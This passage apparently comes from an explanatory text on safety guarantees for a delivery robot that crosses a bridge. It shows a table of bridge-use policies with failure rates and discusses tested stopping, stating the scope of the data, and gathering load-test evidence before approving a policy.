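| Light parcels use the bridge, and heavy ones use it only when the road is closed | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| All parcels use the bridge | 50% | about 50% |

The engineer can also program the robot to stop before it leaves the region. This helps only if stopping has been tested in every state where the robot might need to stop, which requires drills like those described above.

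The guarantee should also state the date of the data, the starting conditions, the disturbances it assumes and how the engineer grouped similar situations. If "light" covers everything up to 200 kilograms but nearly all the light parcels weighed 50 kilograms, the data support the guarantee over a narrower range of weights than the label suggests.

The table also shows that a test with heavy loads on the bridge would be most useful, because the engineer needs evidence about them to approve the third policy. That evidence could come from an inspector's load certificate, or from 3,000 crossings with sandbags in place of parcels and nobody underneath.
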